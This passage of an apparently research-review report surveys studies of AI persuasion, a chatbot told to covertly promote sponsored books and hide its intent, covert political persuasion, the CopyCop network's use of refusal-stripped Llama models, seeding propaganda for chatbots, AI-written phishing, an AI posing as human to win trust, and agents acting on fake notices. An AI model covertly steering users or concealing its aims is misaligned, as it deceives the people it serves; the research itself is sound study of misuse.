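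The study also tested whether AI is persuasive because it expresses conviction. Liu and colleagues had found that words such as "completely" and "absolutely" accounted for a small part of Claude's advantage over people. In the 2026 study, the AI used fewer such words and fewer hedges than the human persuaders, and adjusting for these differences did not reduce its lead. A model can evidently out-persuade champion debaters without using more emphatic language than they do.

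In short text messages or social media posts, a model cannot use much of its advantage in volume. But even the limited version matched some of the world's best debaters, and an operator misusing a model can run many copies at once.

In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with an unrelated conversation, the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence and the fundraisers raised it by 7 pence. The AI had instructions to give concrete facts about what donations achieve.

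Most of these effects faded. After five to ten months, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people who answered a follow-up survey, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When the researchers offered people a new bonus about four and a half months later, the effect on donations had also disappeared. Fading is a bigger obstacle to changing an election than to getting someone to make a single payment.

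### Warmth and tailoring

The evidence that a friendly manner and a personal touch make an AI more persuasive is mixed. Yazan, Verberne and Situmeang (2026), in *Personalized to Persuade*, asked 407 people to decide whether a fictional city should follow its experts' advice and set aside money for the risks of a new flood barrier. Each person then talked to an AI assistant that used the same prepared arguments against the experts. The assistant's tone was either neutral or warm, with greetings, praise and emojis, and its explanation was either general or tailored to the person's work, studies or hobbies.

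The neutral assistant with the general explanation reduced people's confidence in the experts the most. Warmth alone and tailoring alone each made the assistant less persuasive. Together they made it about as persuasive as the neutral, general version, but not more so. In all four versions, most people who had first approved the experts' budget rejected it after the conversation, and there was no significant difference between versions in how often people followed the AI.

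The study tested only one form of each trait. An assistant that announces it will explain a flood barrier in terms of someone's hobby may seem clumsy, and more natural tailoring might work better. But Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues tried three ways of personalizing political arguments, including fine-tuning and a personalized reward model, and the average gain was only 0.4 points.

### Selective hedging

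Whoever runs a model can also make it sound less sure about alternatives to what they are promoting. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026), 2,012 people who read e-books each chose one to receive from a catalog of real titles. The software randomly marked one book in five as sponsored. When people used a search engine that ranked sponsored books first, 22.4% chose one, close to the 20% expected by chance. The share was only slightly higher, at 26.8%, with a chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally. When the chatbot had instructions to promote the sponsored books, 61.2% chose one.

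The five models in the experiment included two with open weights, DeepSeek v3.2 and Qwen3 235B, and the researchers found no significant differences between models. Only 22.3% of the people who talked to the promoting chatbot said they had noticed any bias. When the researchers also told the chatbot to hide its intent, 40.7% of people still chose a sponsored book, and only 14.6% noticed bias.

Salvi and colleagues looked for persuasive techniques in the conversations and estimated how strongly each one predicted the choice of a sponsored book:

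| Technique | Difference in use between sponsored and unsponsored books | Link with choosing a sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional praise | 96 points more for sponsored | Not significant |
| Tailoring the description to the reader | 65 points more for sponsored | 11.8 points |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 points more for unsponsored | 20.9 points |
| Flat, brief descriptions | 42 points more for unsponsored | 18.9 points |

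The two techniques with the strongest links made the other books sound less appealing. The models chose when to use each technique, so these figures do not prove cause and effect. A reader who already liked a sponsored book might have led the model to describe the others less favorably. Praise may also have had an effect that the analysis could not detect, because the models praised nearly every sponsored book.

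Selective hedging can steer a choice without making a text more confident overall, because the choice depends on how the options compare. Suppose a chatbot describes five books, one of them sponsored, and each description scores 70 out of 100 for confidence. If the chatbot adds caveats that lower the four unsponsored descriptions to 50, the sponsored book leads by 20 points, even though the average for the whole text falls from 70 to 54. Raising the sponsored description to 90 would create the same lead, but the description would sound more like a sales pitch. The models in the experiment did both. Their descriptions of sponsored books sounded more confident and were about 67 words longer.

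The same arithmetic limits steering, because adding the same amount of confidence to every sentence would raise all five descriptions about equally and give the sponsored book no advantage. Selective hedging requires the model to treat each option differently, which an ordinary instruction can achieve. Such hedging would also escape a check that measures only a text's overall confidence.

### Eight weeks of covert persuasion

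The shoppers had asked for recommendations and were about to choose. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion in everyday use, when people are mostly thinking about other things. They built a general-purpose chatbot that ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. After four weeks of ordinary use, they randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups for the next eight weeks.

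In the covert group, the chatbot argued briefly against the person's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into a conversation. The other two groups used the ordinary chatbot, and at the end, people in one of them had a single conversation in which an AI openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the one open conversation moved them by 0.36, about ten times as much. If the policy had been on a ballot, these shifts would have changed the vote by about 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively.

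The covert chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the covert group never saw a mention, even after the researchers added features that encouraged people to discuss economics. When the subject came up, the sentences that named it usually totaled about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation.

Lack of exposure does not explain the whole gap. For people who received a covert argument because of their assignment, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations. People with more openings for such arguments received over twice as many as those with the fewest, but they did not change their minds more. The comparison also favors the open conversation because the researchers measured its effect immediately. Among people who had an opening for a covert argument in the day before the final survey, the effect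 of being in the covert group was 0.099, though this comparison is less reliable because people's own behavior determined who was included.

The covert group also rated the chatbot as slightly more biased and was less willing to keep using it. A company whose chatbot argued more often or more forcefully might persuade more people but would risk losing more users. Someone who sets up their own chatbot with an open-weight model faces the same risk and must also attract users.

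Velez and colleagues deliberately used restrained instructions, and a provider that trained its model to persuade might be more persuasive. But they also chose an issue on which they expected opinions to be easy to move, and they paid people to use the chatbot.

### Comparing results from different experiments

It is tempting to rank all these methods by the size of their effects, but the numbers measure different things. Velez and colleagues report their main results in standard deviations:

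effect = (average with persuasion − average without) / standard deviation of the ratings

The open conversation in their study moved opinions by 0.36 standard deviations, which was 0.49 points on a five-point scale, or about 12% of the distance from one end to the other. It also changed hypothetical votes by 21 percentage points. That figure isn't comparable with the 9.4-point average in the 2025 study, because the 21 points count people who changed sides and the 9.4 points are an average movement on a scale.

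The comparison groups differ too, and a method can look more powerful simply because the alternative was weaker. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues gave their control group a chat about a neutral topic. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026), some control participants watched a nonpolitical video. Salvi and colleagues compared a persuasive chatbot with a search engine that already favored sponsored books.

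An effect on opinions also doesn't reliably predict an effect on actions. In two studies, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that conversations with AI raised the share of people who signed a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the methods that changed opinions most were not the ones that led to the most signatures. People changed their opinions more when they felt they had learned more, but this feeling was not linked to signing. The most effective method for spreading a false belief may therefore work poorly for getting people to act.

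Comparisons between randomly assigned groups are still fair when they are made within one experiment, on the same scale and at the same time. In such comparisons, limiting the AI's length and speed reduced its effect by 4.2 points in the 2026 study, and selection by a reward model added 2.3 points for open-weight models in the 2025 study. Neither study randomly varied how confident the AI sounded, so their results don't show how many points a more confident tone would have added.

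Wu and colleagues varied both tone and detail, and removing hedges mattered at least as much as adding detail. But their detailed answers contained only a few more facts than the brief ones, whereas the unrestricted AI in the 2026 study made about 25 more claims per conversation than the restricted one. Ordinary models already sound sure most of the time, so a misuser probably has less to gain from removing hedges than from adding information, choosing among replies or reaching people just before a decision.

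## Open models in disinformation

In the persuasion experiments, researchers paid people to read AI-written text or chat with the AI, but a disinformation operation has to find its own audience. There is strong evidence that at least one such operation uses open-weight models, and some evidence that people believe AI-written propaganda. There is no public evidence that any operation has used a steering direction.

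### CopyCop

The best-documented case is CopyCop, a Russian network also known as Storm-1516. *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets* (2025), by the security company Recorded Future, attributes the network's websites to John Mark Dougan, a former US sheriff's deputy living in Russia. Dougan had support from a Moscow think tank, the Center for Geopolitical Expertise, and from the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Recorded Future counted more than 300 sites that the network had set up in 2025 by September. Most posed as news outlets, and a few as fact-checkers or political parties. VIGINUM, the French agency that tracks foreign interference online, analyzed 77 of the network's operations up to March 2025.

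CopyCop uses its language model mainly to produce filler. The model rewrites articles from real news outlets, and the network publishes them in bulk so that its sites look like working newspapers. The network's main fakes are forged documents, deepfake videos and interviews with supposed whistleblowers. Recorded Future believes the think tank and sometimes Dougan prepare these. A site may carry only rewritten news until the operators need somewhere to publish a fake, which friendly influencers then spread on social media. Of 35 new sites aimed at Americans, only six had carried an original fake or been mentioned on social media.

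Some of the fakes reach large audiences. In November 2025, a copy of the *New York Post*'s gossip page reported that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, had bought Bill Cosby's former townhouse. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s biggest disinformation machine isn’t RT* (2025) reports that the story drew 19.8 million views across 5,087 posts, or about 3,900 views per post. Recorded Future also rated CopyCop's stories as routinely reaching categories three and four on the Breakout Scale, which grades influence operations from one to six by how far their content spreads. Stories in those categories spread across several platforms and sometimes into mainstream media. These figures don't show how many people believed the fakes, or how many read the AI-written filler.

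### How investigators identified the model

Evidence that CopyCop runs its own models comes from several sources. At a meeting in Moscow in January 2025, Dougan complained about the Western bias of existing models and mentioned an "uncensored" version of Meta's Llama. He also said he had asked the Russian state news agency TASS for articles to use in fine-tuning. In a French television interview, he said he hosted his own models, and the footage showed software for doing so. Recorded Future found a login page for such a system on a web domain tied to him. The *Washington Post* and the US Treasury had already reported that the GRU paid for his servers.

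The evidence for which model was used is weaker. One article included a stray model output that gave a knowledge cutoff of January 2023, close to the March 2023 cutoff Recorded Future gives for the Llama model it suspects. Such outputs are often wrong about the cutoff. Recorded Future named two likely candidates, both third-party versions of Llama 3 8B modified not to refuse requests, because they were the most popular of their kind.

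Icard, Vuichard and colleagues (2026), in *Propaganda Forensics*, tested the attribution on 2,646 French articles from 84 of the network's sites. Their method relies on the tendency of language models to change AI-written text less than human-written text when asked to rewrite it. They had seven models rewrite the propaganda and 2,385 genuine press articles, then compared each rewrite with its original:

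similarity = 1 − (number of single-character edits / length of the longer text)

If turning a 1,000-character article into a rewrite of the same length takes 300 edits, the similarity is 0.7. All three Llama 3 models changed the propaganda less than the genuine articles, as expected if CopyCop used Llama 3. But so did Mistral 7B and a model based on it, which nobody had suspected, and the difference was largest for Mistral 7B. Google's Gemma changed the propaganda more than the genuine articles, and Qwen showed no significant difference. The results are consistent with the use of Llama 3 but don't distinguish it from the Mistral models. CopyCop may also have used a Mistral model, or the method may respond to something that the Llama and Mistral models have in common.

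Investigators had to rely on such clues because CopyCop ran the model on its own servers, so Meta had no logs to search and no account to close. The provider of a hosted model can intervene, as OpenAI did in a case reported in SC Media UK's *OpenAI disrupts Russian-linked AI influence campaign targeting Western audiences*.

Most of what outsiders know about CopyCop's models comes from Dougan's public remarks and the network's mistakes. Icard and colleagues found stray instructions or comments from the model on 50 of the 84 French sites, although they used another model to find them and did not check its accuracy against human labels. Recorded Future suggests that removing a model's refusals can make it worse at following instructions, which would make such mistakes more common. Operators who switch to a newer, more capable open-weight model will probably leave fewer clues.

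### The network in 2026

The network remained active in 2026. Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026), summarizing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that new material appeared almost daily in late March and early April. Several dozen items were about Hungary's election and more than 25 about Armenia. Shortly before the US elections in November, YAC News' *Russian Storm-1516 influence operation boosts Trump and GOP, targets Democratic Senate candidates* (2026) described false claims about three Democratic candidates.

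That month, hackers published data from Dougan's computers. Bernhard's *„Dein Kampf ist an der Informationsfront“* (2026) reports that the data includes a simulation of a program he built to spread disinformation articles in bulk with the help of AI. The data also strengthens the evidence of GRU involvement. DFRLab's *Uncovering the digital infrastructure behind Russian interference in Armenian elections* (2026) notes that VIGINUM had corroborated a suspected GRU officer's links to the network but could not confirm his direct involvement. Hock's *Hack Exposes Inner Workings of Russian Influence Operation „Storm-1516“* (2026) reports that the leak shows a man whom earlier media reports place in the same GRU unit regularly sent Dougan proof of payment for running the fake sites in 2022 and 2023.

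Running the network does not seem to have made Dougan rich. Lyndell (2026), in *Johnny on the spot*, uses the same leak to describe him as nearly broke and angry about Russian internet censorship.

The best evidence about CopyCop's models concerns articles published up to December 2025, so its current models are less clear. Other operations also publish AI-written text, but readers can rarely tell from the text alone whether an open-weight model produced it. *AI Propaganda factories with language models* (2025) argues that small models on ordinary hardware could sustain an operation by keeping invented personas consistent for long periods. Its evidence is about what such models can do and doesn't show how often anyone uses them this way.

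### Sounding like a newspaper

News reports usually state events flatly, without mentioning the writer. Readers associate this style with reporters and editors who have checked the facts, so a false story written the same way can seem more credible. The style also suits persuasion, since plain statements changed beliefs the most in the experiment by Wu and colleagues.

In June 2025, the CopyCop site Silver City News published an "exclusive" about a massive Russian attack supposedly planned on Ukrainian cities. The article cited Western media and allegedly leaked NATO intelligence. The operators failed to delete a note from the model at the end, which described the article's tone as "objective and factual", though a model can produce that tone just as easily when the intelligence doesn't exist.

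Much of the French filler was less convincing as journalism. Icard and colleagues compared it with genuine press articles on similar topics:

| Measure | Genuine press | CopyCop |
|---|---|---|
| Share of sentences containing a quotation | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| Subjectivity score | 0.48 | 0.54 |
| Objectivity score | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| Articles sharing more than half their sentences with another article | 2.5% | 10% |

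The CopyCop articles were also vaguer and more negative. A vague accusation can sound as certain as a precise one but gives readers less to check.

Some of these differences probably come from the model's instructions. In one article, the model left a checklist showing that its instructions included removing references to other media, condemning the French and Ukrainian presidents and speaking well of Vladimir Putin. An article that follows such instructions will contain few sources and many opinions, so it will read less like a news report. The comparison can't separate the effect of the instructions from that of AI authorship, because the genuine articles had both human writers and different aims.

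Icard and colleagues found 81 articles in which the model wrote in a persona, usually that of an expert claiming more than 30 years of experience. Most of these articles were on a single site.

Operators can also make false stories look credible by copying a news outlet's logo. Euromaidan Press reports that NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, found the network had impersonated nine real outlets, including Al Arabiya and *The Sun*. NewsGuard's *Hijacking Trusted Media Brands* reports that Russian use of this tactic grew 850% in a year. In September 2026, DFRLab described how coordinated accounts and sites spread a false claim, attributed to Politico, in 18 languages within 29 hours. The article's tone may hardly matter to a reader who sees only a headline and a familiar logo.

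### Whether people believe it

The main experiments on AI-written propaganda used GPT-3, an OpenAI model now several generations old. In *How persuasive is AI-generated propaganda?*, Goldstein, Chao and colleagues (2024) surveyed 8,221 US adults in December 2021. They took six articles from real Russian or Iranian campaigns and had GPT-3 write three articles on each topic. They asked participants whether they agreed with each original article's main claim, such as that Saudi Arabia had promised to help pay for the US border wall.

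| What participants had read on the topic | Share who agreed with the claim |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 24.4% |
| GPT-3 articles | 43.5% |
| GPT-3 articles, without the two that missed the point | 45.6% |
| GPT-3 articles written from better instructions | 46.4% |
| The original propaganda | 47.4% |
| The most persuasive GPT-3 article on each topic, from better instructions | 52.7% |

GPT-3 was nearly as persuasive as the original writers, and a little human effort closed most of the remaining gap. That improvement is probably overstated, because the researchers used the survey results to identify the most persuasive articles, and a propagandist would not have those results in advance.

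The survey measured agreement immediately after people read an article the researchers gave them. It shows that AI-written propaganda can change minds once people read it, but not how many people would choose to read it or how long the effect would last. Only 38.7% of readers found the original propaganda trustworthy, so some people evidently accepted a claim without trusting the article it appeared in.

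In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly before and after it adopted AI. The site posed as a Washington news outlet but was part of a Russian operation. Until September 2023, it copied articles from other sites almost word for word. It then began rewriting them with a model that, according to one leaked note, was GPT-3. The researchers examined 22,889 articles from April to November 2023.

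After the switch, the site published 2.4 times as many articles per day as in its busier period before it. To measure how many topics the articles covered, the researchers used entropy:

H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ

Here pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. Entropy is zero for an article about a single topic and rises as an article mixes more topics more evenly. Average entropy rose from 0.29 to 0.45.

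Control over tone helps explain this change. When DC Weekly could only copy articles, it had to rely on a few highly partisan sites that already had the slant it wanted. With a model, it could take a story from a mainstream outlet and add the slant itself. Notes that the model left in published articles mention a "cynical tone" toward the US government and NATO, and favorable treatment of Republicans.

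In a survey experiment, articles DC Weekly published after it began using GPT-3 were as persuasive as its earlier ones, and participants found the site no less credible, so it had raised its output without an apparent loss of quality. Wack and colleagues could not rule out that the operators changed something else at the same time, such as how they organized their work. Current models write much better than GPT-3, so these results are a poor guide to how persuasive a new operation's articles would be.

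### No known use of steering directions

No public case shows a disinformation operation using a steering direction to change a model's tone. Leaked notes show that CopyCop and DC Weekly used written instructions, and Dougan also mentioned fine-tuning.

This absence is only weak evidence that nobody uses steering. An instruction in a prompt can end up in the published article, but steering involves no text that could leak this way. Investigators would probably need the operator's files to detect it.

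A better reason to doubt that steering is common is that operators have little need for it. A simple instruction was enough to make the models sound cynical or factual, and prompting usually works at least as well as steering. *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys ways people could use models to create misleading content, such as writing false news, tailoring it to an audience and rewording it to evade detection. Operators can do all of these with written instructions.

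### Is distribution the bottleneck?

Some researchers think that disinformation is limited less by the quality of its text than by distribution and by how much people want to hear it. A rough formula shows why:

total effect ≈ number of people reached × average effect per reader

In the experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, ordinary GPT-3 articles had an average effect of 19.1 percentage points and the most persuasive ones 28.3, or about 1.5 times as much. Reach varies far more than persuasiveness. Most of CopyCop's new American sites had attracted no attention on social media, while the townhouse story drew almost 20 million views. An operator would usually gain more from one popular influencer than from improving the tone of its articles.

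Other operations fit this pattern. In April 2026, DFRLab described a campaign against Tibetans by the China-linked network Spamouflage as increasingly sophisticated but limited in reach. Russia's Internet Research Agency reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users around the 2016 US election without a language model. According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, the agency had a staff of 400, and researchers still debate its impact.

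A study summarized in infoDOCKET's *New Research* (2026) found no statistically significant evidence that the growth of AI writing had made the web less accurate by mid-2025. Such a decline might be expected if easily produced text were enough to spread falsehoods. However, the study sampled websites in general, and propaganda is a small part of these.

Fakes depend on people who want to repeat them. EDMO's *Storm-1516* notes that Western politicians, especially on the far right, have sometimes repeated the network's stories, unwittingly or opportunistically. But repetition doesn't guarantee political success. Hungary's prime minister, Viktor Orban, lost the April 2026 election despite the dozens of fakes about it, though they may still have had some effect.

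Goldstein and colleagues point out that propagandists who spend less on writing can spend more on distribution, such as fake accounts and credible-looking websites. Models can also help a message spread by rewording it. Repeating a claim makes it seem truer (the illusory truth effect), but identical posts are easy to spot. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* examines whether operators could use AI to repeat one message in many wordings.

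Propagandists now also write for search engines and chatbots, which can repeat their claims to people who would never visit their sites. InternetUA's *Росія масово створює сайти із пропагандою та фейками, щоб маніпулювати ШІ* (2026), citing a Bloomberg investigation, reports that internal documents from the Social Design Agency, a Russian company under Western sanctions, describe a plan for about 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany. Gault (2026), in *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results*, describes an Israeli-funded think tank that publishes AI-written essays to influence chatbots.

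Some evidence suggests that this can work. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. Each model repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-aligned sites in about 70% of 128 answers. The models had few other sources on these subjects, so the rate for ordinary questions is probably much lower.

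Propaganda can also enter a model during training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found that Llama 3.1 405B could sometimes reproduce the rest of a propaganda article almost word for word when given its opening sentence.

The distribution argument is convincing for articles that have to attract human readers, but weaker for text aimed at chatbots, because publishing many pages on a neglected subject can itself secure an audience. The tone of the original page may then matter little to the final reader, since the chatbot restates the claim in its own, usually confident, words.

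## Open models in fraud

A disinformation campaign can succeed by shifting many people's opinions slightly, but a fraud needs one person to do one costly thing, such as send money or give away a password. A thousand people who find a story a little more plausible but don't pay are worth nothing to a fraudster. Roughly,

takings ≈ people contacted × share who pay × average loss

The share who pay can be tiny, because contacting people is cheap and a single victim can lose their savings.

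*SoK* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on phishing messages written with language models. Phishing messages trick people into harmful actions such as revealing passwords. The paper divides a typical message into a false scenario or identity, a requested action, cues that encourage the reader to comply, and a means of acting, such as a link. Tone mainly affects the identity and the cues. An official tone makes it easier to believe the message comes from a bank or an employer, and an urgent tone discourages the reader from checking. ASIS International reports an FBI warning that fraudsters use emotion to make people panic and act faster.

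Different frauds need different tones. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center lists $3 billion in US losses for 2025 from business email compromise, in which criminals often pose as an executive or a supplier. Fake technical support cost another $2.1 billion and government impersonation about $0.8 billion. All three rely heavily on claimed authority. Investment scams ($8.6 billion) and romance scams ($0.9 billion) often depend on trust that the criminal has built over weeks, and a commanding tone could ruin them.

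### Losses and AI's share

Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from internet crime in 2025, including $17.7 billion from fraud, according to HSToday's *Cryptocurrency, AI and Cyber Scams Cost U.S. Almost $21 Billion in 2025*. The FBI's annual report had a section on AI for the first time, which covered 22,364 complaints (about 2% of all complaints) and $893 million in losses (about 4% of all losses).

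The average loss in an AI-linked complaint was about $40,000, roughly twice the average for all complaints. This doesn't show that AI makes fraud more costly, because investment scams, which can take very large sums with or without AI, accounted for $632 million of the AI-linked losses, according to iTnews' *AI-assisted fraud makes big debut in FBI's cybercrime stats*. People aged 60 and over reported $7.7 billion in total losses, $352 million of which AARP links to AI.

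The FBI says its AI figures may be too low. Victims often can't tell whether AI wrote a message, which means many complaints will not mention it. The figures also include deepfakes, so they don't measure AI-written text alone. Chen and colleagues cite reported losses of just $10.3 million in 2025 from phishing that involved language models.

They also cite an industry report that found signs of AI use in 82.6% of phishing emails. Both figures can be right, since most phishing emails never cost anyone money, and an email may show such signs when its sender used AI only to correct the grammar.

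Much fraud also goes unreported. Fortune's *'What a fool I was'* (2026) gives a different total for reported scam losses, a record $15.9 billion, and cites estimates of more than $500 billion a year. If those estimates are roughly right, most losses are unreported, and AI's share of them is unknown.

### Who clicks on AI-written phishing

For *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, Heiding and Lermen (2025) sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers from two seniors' organizations in California. Each person received one to three emails, and 12 people (11%) clicked a link. With so few participants, the true rate among similar volunteers could plausibly be from 6% to 18%.

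The experiment shows that some older people will click on a link in an AI-written email. Nobody received human-written emails for comparison, so the results don't show whether AI made the emails more deceptive. The links led to a page that explained the study, so the experiment didn't measure losses. One man who clicked, a retired physician aged 85, said he had recently almost lost money in a real scam, but his bank declined the transaction. The volunteers knew they were in a study about emails, which may have made them more careful than usual.

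*Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 17 simulated phishing campaigns that a US university ran on its employees between 2016 and early 2020, before modern chatbots. Employees clicked on 12.5% of the emails, while Heiding and Lermen's volunteers clicked on about 4.5% of theirs. The two studies' participants and emails differed too much to show that AI writes worse phishing emails, but human writers could clearly get many clicks without AI. Clicking was also much more common than giving away a password, with a submission rate of 3.0% in the campaigns that asked for login details.

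### Personal details

Personal details can make phishing more believable. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 US workers about their jobs and had GPT-4o write phishing emails for each of them, using different amounts of this information. The workers rated how convincing each email was and chose whether they would open the link, investigate, delete the email or report it.

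| Information available to the model | How convincing (0–100) | Would open the link |
|---|---|---|
| Workplace | 56.6 | 31.9% |
| Also name and job title | 59.5 | 36.4% |
| Also job responsibilities | 60.7 | 36.3% |
| Also a coworker's name and a shared project | 64.3 | 43.0% |

Only the last level clearly raised the share of links participants said they would open. Most emails at that level came from an invented person who mentioned the real coworker. Participants said they would open 47.3% of the links in these emails, while the published figures imply about 21% for the other 58. This suggests that the coworker's name mattered more than the amount of detail. But GPT-4o chose when to mention the coworker, so those emails may have differed in other ways.

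These are stated intentions. The participants knew that every email was simulated phishing, and none of the links worked. They had also supplied accurate details about themselves, which a criminal would have to find and might get partly wrong.

Francia and colleagues also asked what had made emails more or less convincing, and scored each theme by

net score = 100 × (positive comments − negative comments) / (positive comments + negative comments)

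Personal relevance scored +34, while style, which included tone, clarity and formatting, scored −7. Participants mentioned the two equally often, but style counted against an email slightly more often than in its favor. A casual greeting seemed normal in one office and suspicious in another. The requested action (−53) and the choice of email as the channel (−87) raised far more suspicion. Better wording may not make a message convincing if it asks for something unusual or comes through the wrong channel.

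### Authority, urgency and certainty

Claimed authority doesn't always help a fraudster. Hydari and colleagues summarize two large field studies with opposite results. Williams and colleagues (2018) found that authority and urgency cues raised clicks among about 62,000 staff in the UK, while Wright and colleagues (2014) found that authority lowered compliance among 2,624 students. One possible reason is that employees, unlike students, are used to acting on instructions from managers they rarely meet.

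Detection studies have mixed results too. Chen and colleagues report that adding authority made phishing harder to recognize, while messages that relied on scarcity, such as a limited offer, were easier to spot. But *A Survey on the Principles of Persuasion as a Social Engineering Strategy* (2024) covers an experiment in which emails that combined authority and scarcity aroused the most suspicion, even when they were legitimate. People may have learned to associate this combination with fraud.

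The evidence for urgency is somewhat stronger. In *Exploring User Risk Factors and Target Groups for Phishing Victimization in Pakistan* (2025), people were susceptible to 69.5% of emails with urgency cues and 52.9% of those without. The study's significance result comes from Levene's test, which compares the spread of two groups rather than their averages, so it does not show whether this difference is significant. The emails may also have differed in ways other than urgency. In the survey by Francia and colleagues, urgency scored only +5 because almost as many people found a deadline suspicious as found it convincing.

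Time pressure can also come from the victim's own circumstances. Hydari and colleagues describe a study of 133 university finance employees in which those in busier workgroups were more likely to fall for simulated phishing. A fraudster who happens to reach someone on a busy day benefits from that pressure without creating it.

There is almost no direct evidence about how the certainty of a message's wording affects fraud. Culverhouse College of Business' *Don’t Take the Bait* describes an experiment by Tian and colleagues that varied "certainty", but as a property of the reader's emotions. Anger and happiness count as high in certainty, and hope, anxiety and curiosity as low. More people fell for mock phishing emails that evoked pleasant but uncertain feelings. This doesn't show that hedging helps a fraudster, because an email can make someone hopeful about a prize while describing it in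 completely confident language.

None of these phishing studies varied how sure the sender sounded. The closest evidence is the experiment by Wu and colleagues, in which hedges made an AI's answers less persuasive, but its participants were judging claims and had no money at stake. A scammer posing as a bank also has little reason to hedge.

### Trust built over weeks

In a romance-baiting scam, a criminal befriends or courts someone online for weeks, then steers them into a fake investment. For *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in such operations, many of them trafficking victims forced to take part. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87% of the staff found targets and built trust with them, and senior staff then took over to extract the money.

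To test whether AI could build this trust, the researchers had 22 people chat for a week with two partners on WhatsApp. Participants believed both were human, but one was an AI agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o. At the end of the week, each partner asked them to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of them (about ten people), and the human partners persuaded 18% (about four). Participants also reported significantly more trust in the AI overall and sent it most of their messages.

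The AI's success may have had little to do with sounding certain or expert. Participants described it as attentive, positive and a good listener. By contrast, in the study by Yazan and colleagues, warmth alone made an assistant less persuasive. But that study involved one conversation about a flood barrier, while the aim here was friendship. This experiment can't separate the effect of the AI's warmth from that of its greater engagement.

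The comparison is also weak evidence that AI would outperform real scammers. The human partners were recruited from a university and had six hours of training, and they recommended a different app from the AI's. Ten of the 32 people who enrolled dropped out, and those who stayed had agreed to chat with each partner for at least 15 minutes a day, unlike a stranger approached by a scammer. Installing a free app is a much smaller step than handing over savings.

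### AI agents as targets

Fraudsters can also target AI agents, models that use tools such as email or payment systems on someone's behalf. *Beyond Belief* (Kanaan, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on 196 fake notices about matters such as payments, passwords and schedule changes. Each model first rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7. It then received simulated tools and a request from its user to do what the notice said.

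The models often took the harmful action even when they had rated the notice low. Among notices rated 3 or below, the rate of harmful actions ranged from 27% for Gemini 3.6 Flash to 99% for Qwen3 14B. Asking for a rating lowered the rate of harmful actions by an average of 15 percentage points.

To find out how much wording mattered, Kanaan and colleagues added typical signs of a scam, such as spelling mistakes and excessive capitals, to notices and real scam messages. They did not change the claims or the requested actions.

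| Model | Credibility, original wording | Credibility, with scam signs | Harmful actions, original wording | Harmful actions, with scam signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.97 | 1.68 | 77% | 72% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 2.47 | 1.43 | 87% | 83% |
| Qwen3 14B | 3.32 | 1.92 | 98% | 98% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2.00 | 1.36 | 77% | 68% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 1.41 | 1.02 | 28% | 21% |

On average, the more convincing original wording raised credibility ratings by 0.96 points but the rate of harmful actions by only 4.8 percentage points. The invented notices also scored about a point higher for credibility than real scam texts, but the models acted on both at about the same rate.

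The user's request made a much bigger difference. When the user only forwarded the message and asked the model to use its judgment, harmful actions fell by 46%. So in many of the main test's failures, the model was obeying a user who had already been fooled. The type of action also mattered. Gemini refused every invented notice that sought a payment or login details, but acted on 48% of those about schedules and other logistics, which it often could not check.

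Four of the five models were fairly small open-weight models, and the best current agents may behave differently. With these models, at least, a fraudster would gain little by polishing a message.

### Which models fraudsters use

Public loss figures don't show how much fraud involves open-weight models. The FBI's AI category covers complaints that mention AI, and a victim who suspects that AI wrote a message can't tell which model was used.

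The interviews by Gressel and colleagues provide more direct evidence, which points to the use of a closed model. Starting in late 2024, the researchers asked 34 insiders about AI, and all reported using ChatGPT in their daily work. Managers had told them to avoid Chinese models for fear of government surveillance. That would rule out many of the leading open-weight models, although a gang that ran a model on its own machines would have less reason to fear surveillance. The interviews covered one type of scam in Southeast Asia and ended in 2025, so other fraudsters may well use open models, and the same gangs may have switched since.

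The insiders did describe controlling tone by routinely pasting rough drafts into ChatGPT and asking for a particular style, such as that of an upper-class professional. As with CopyCop, ordinary written instructions were apparently enough, and the researchers report no use of steering directions.

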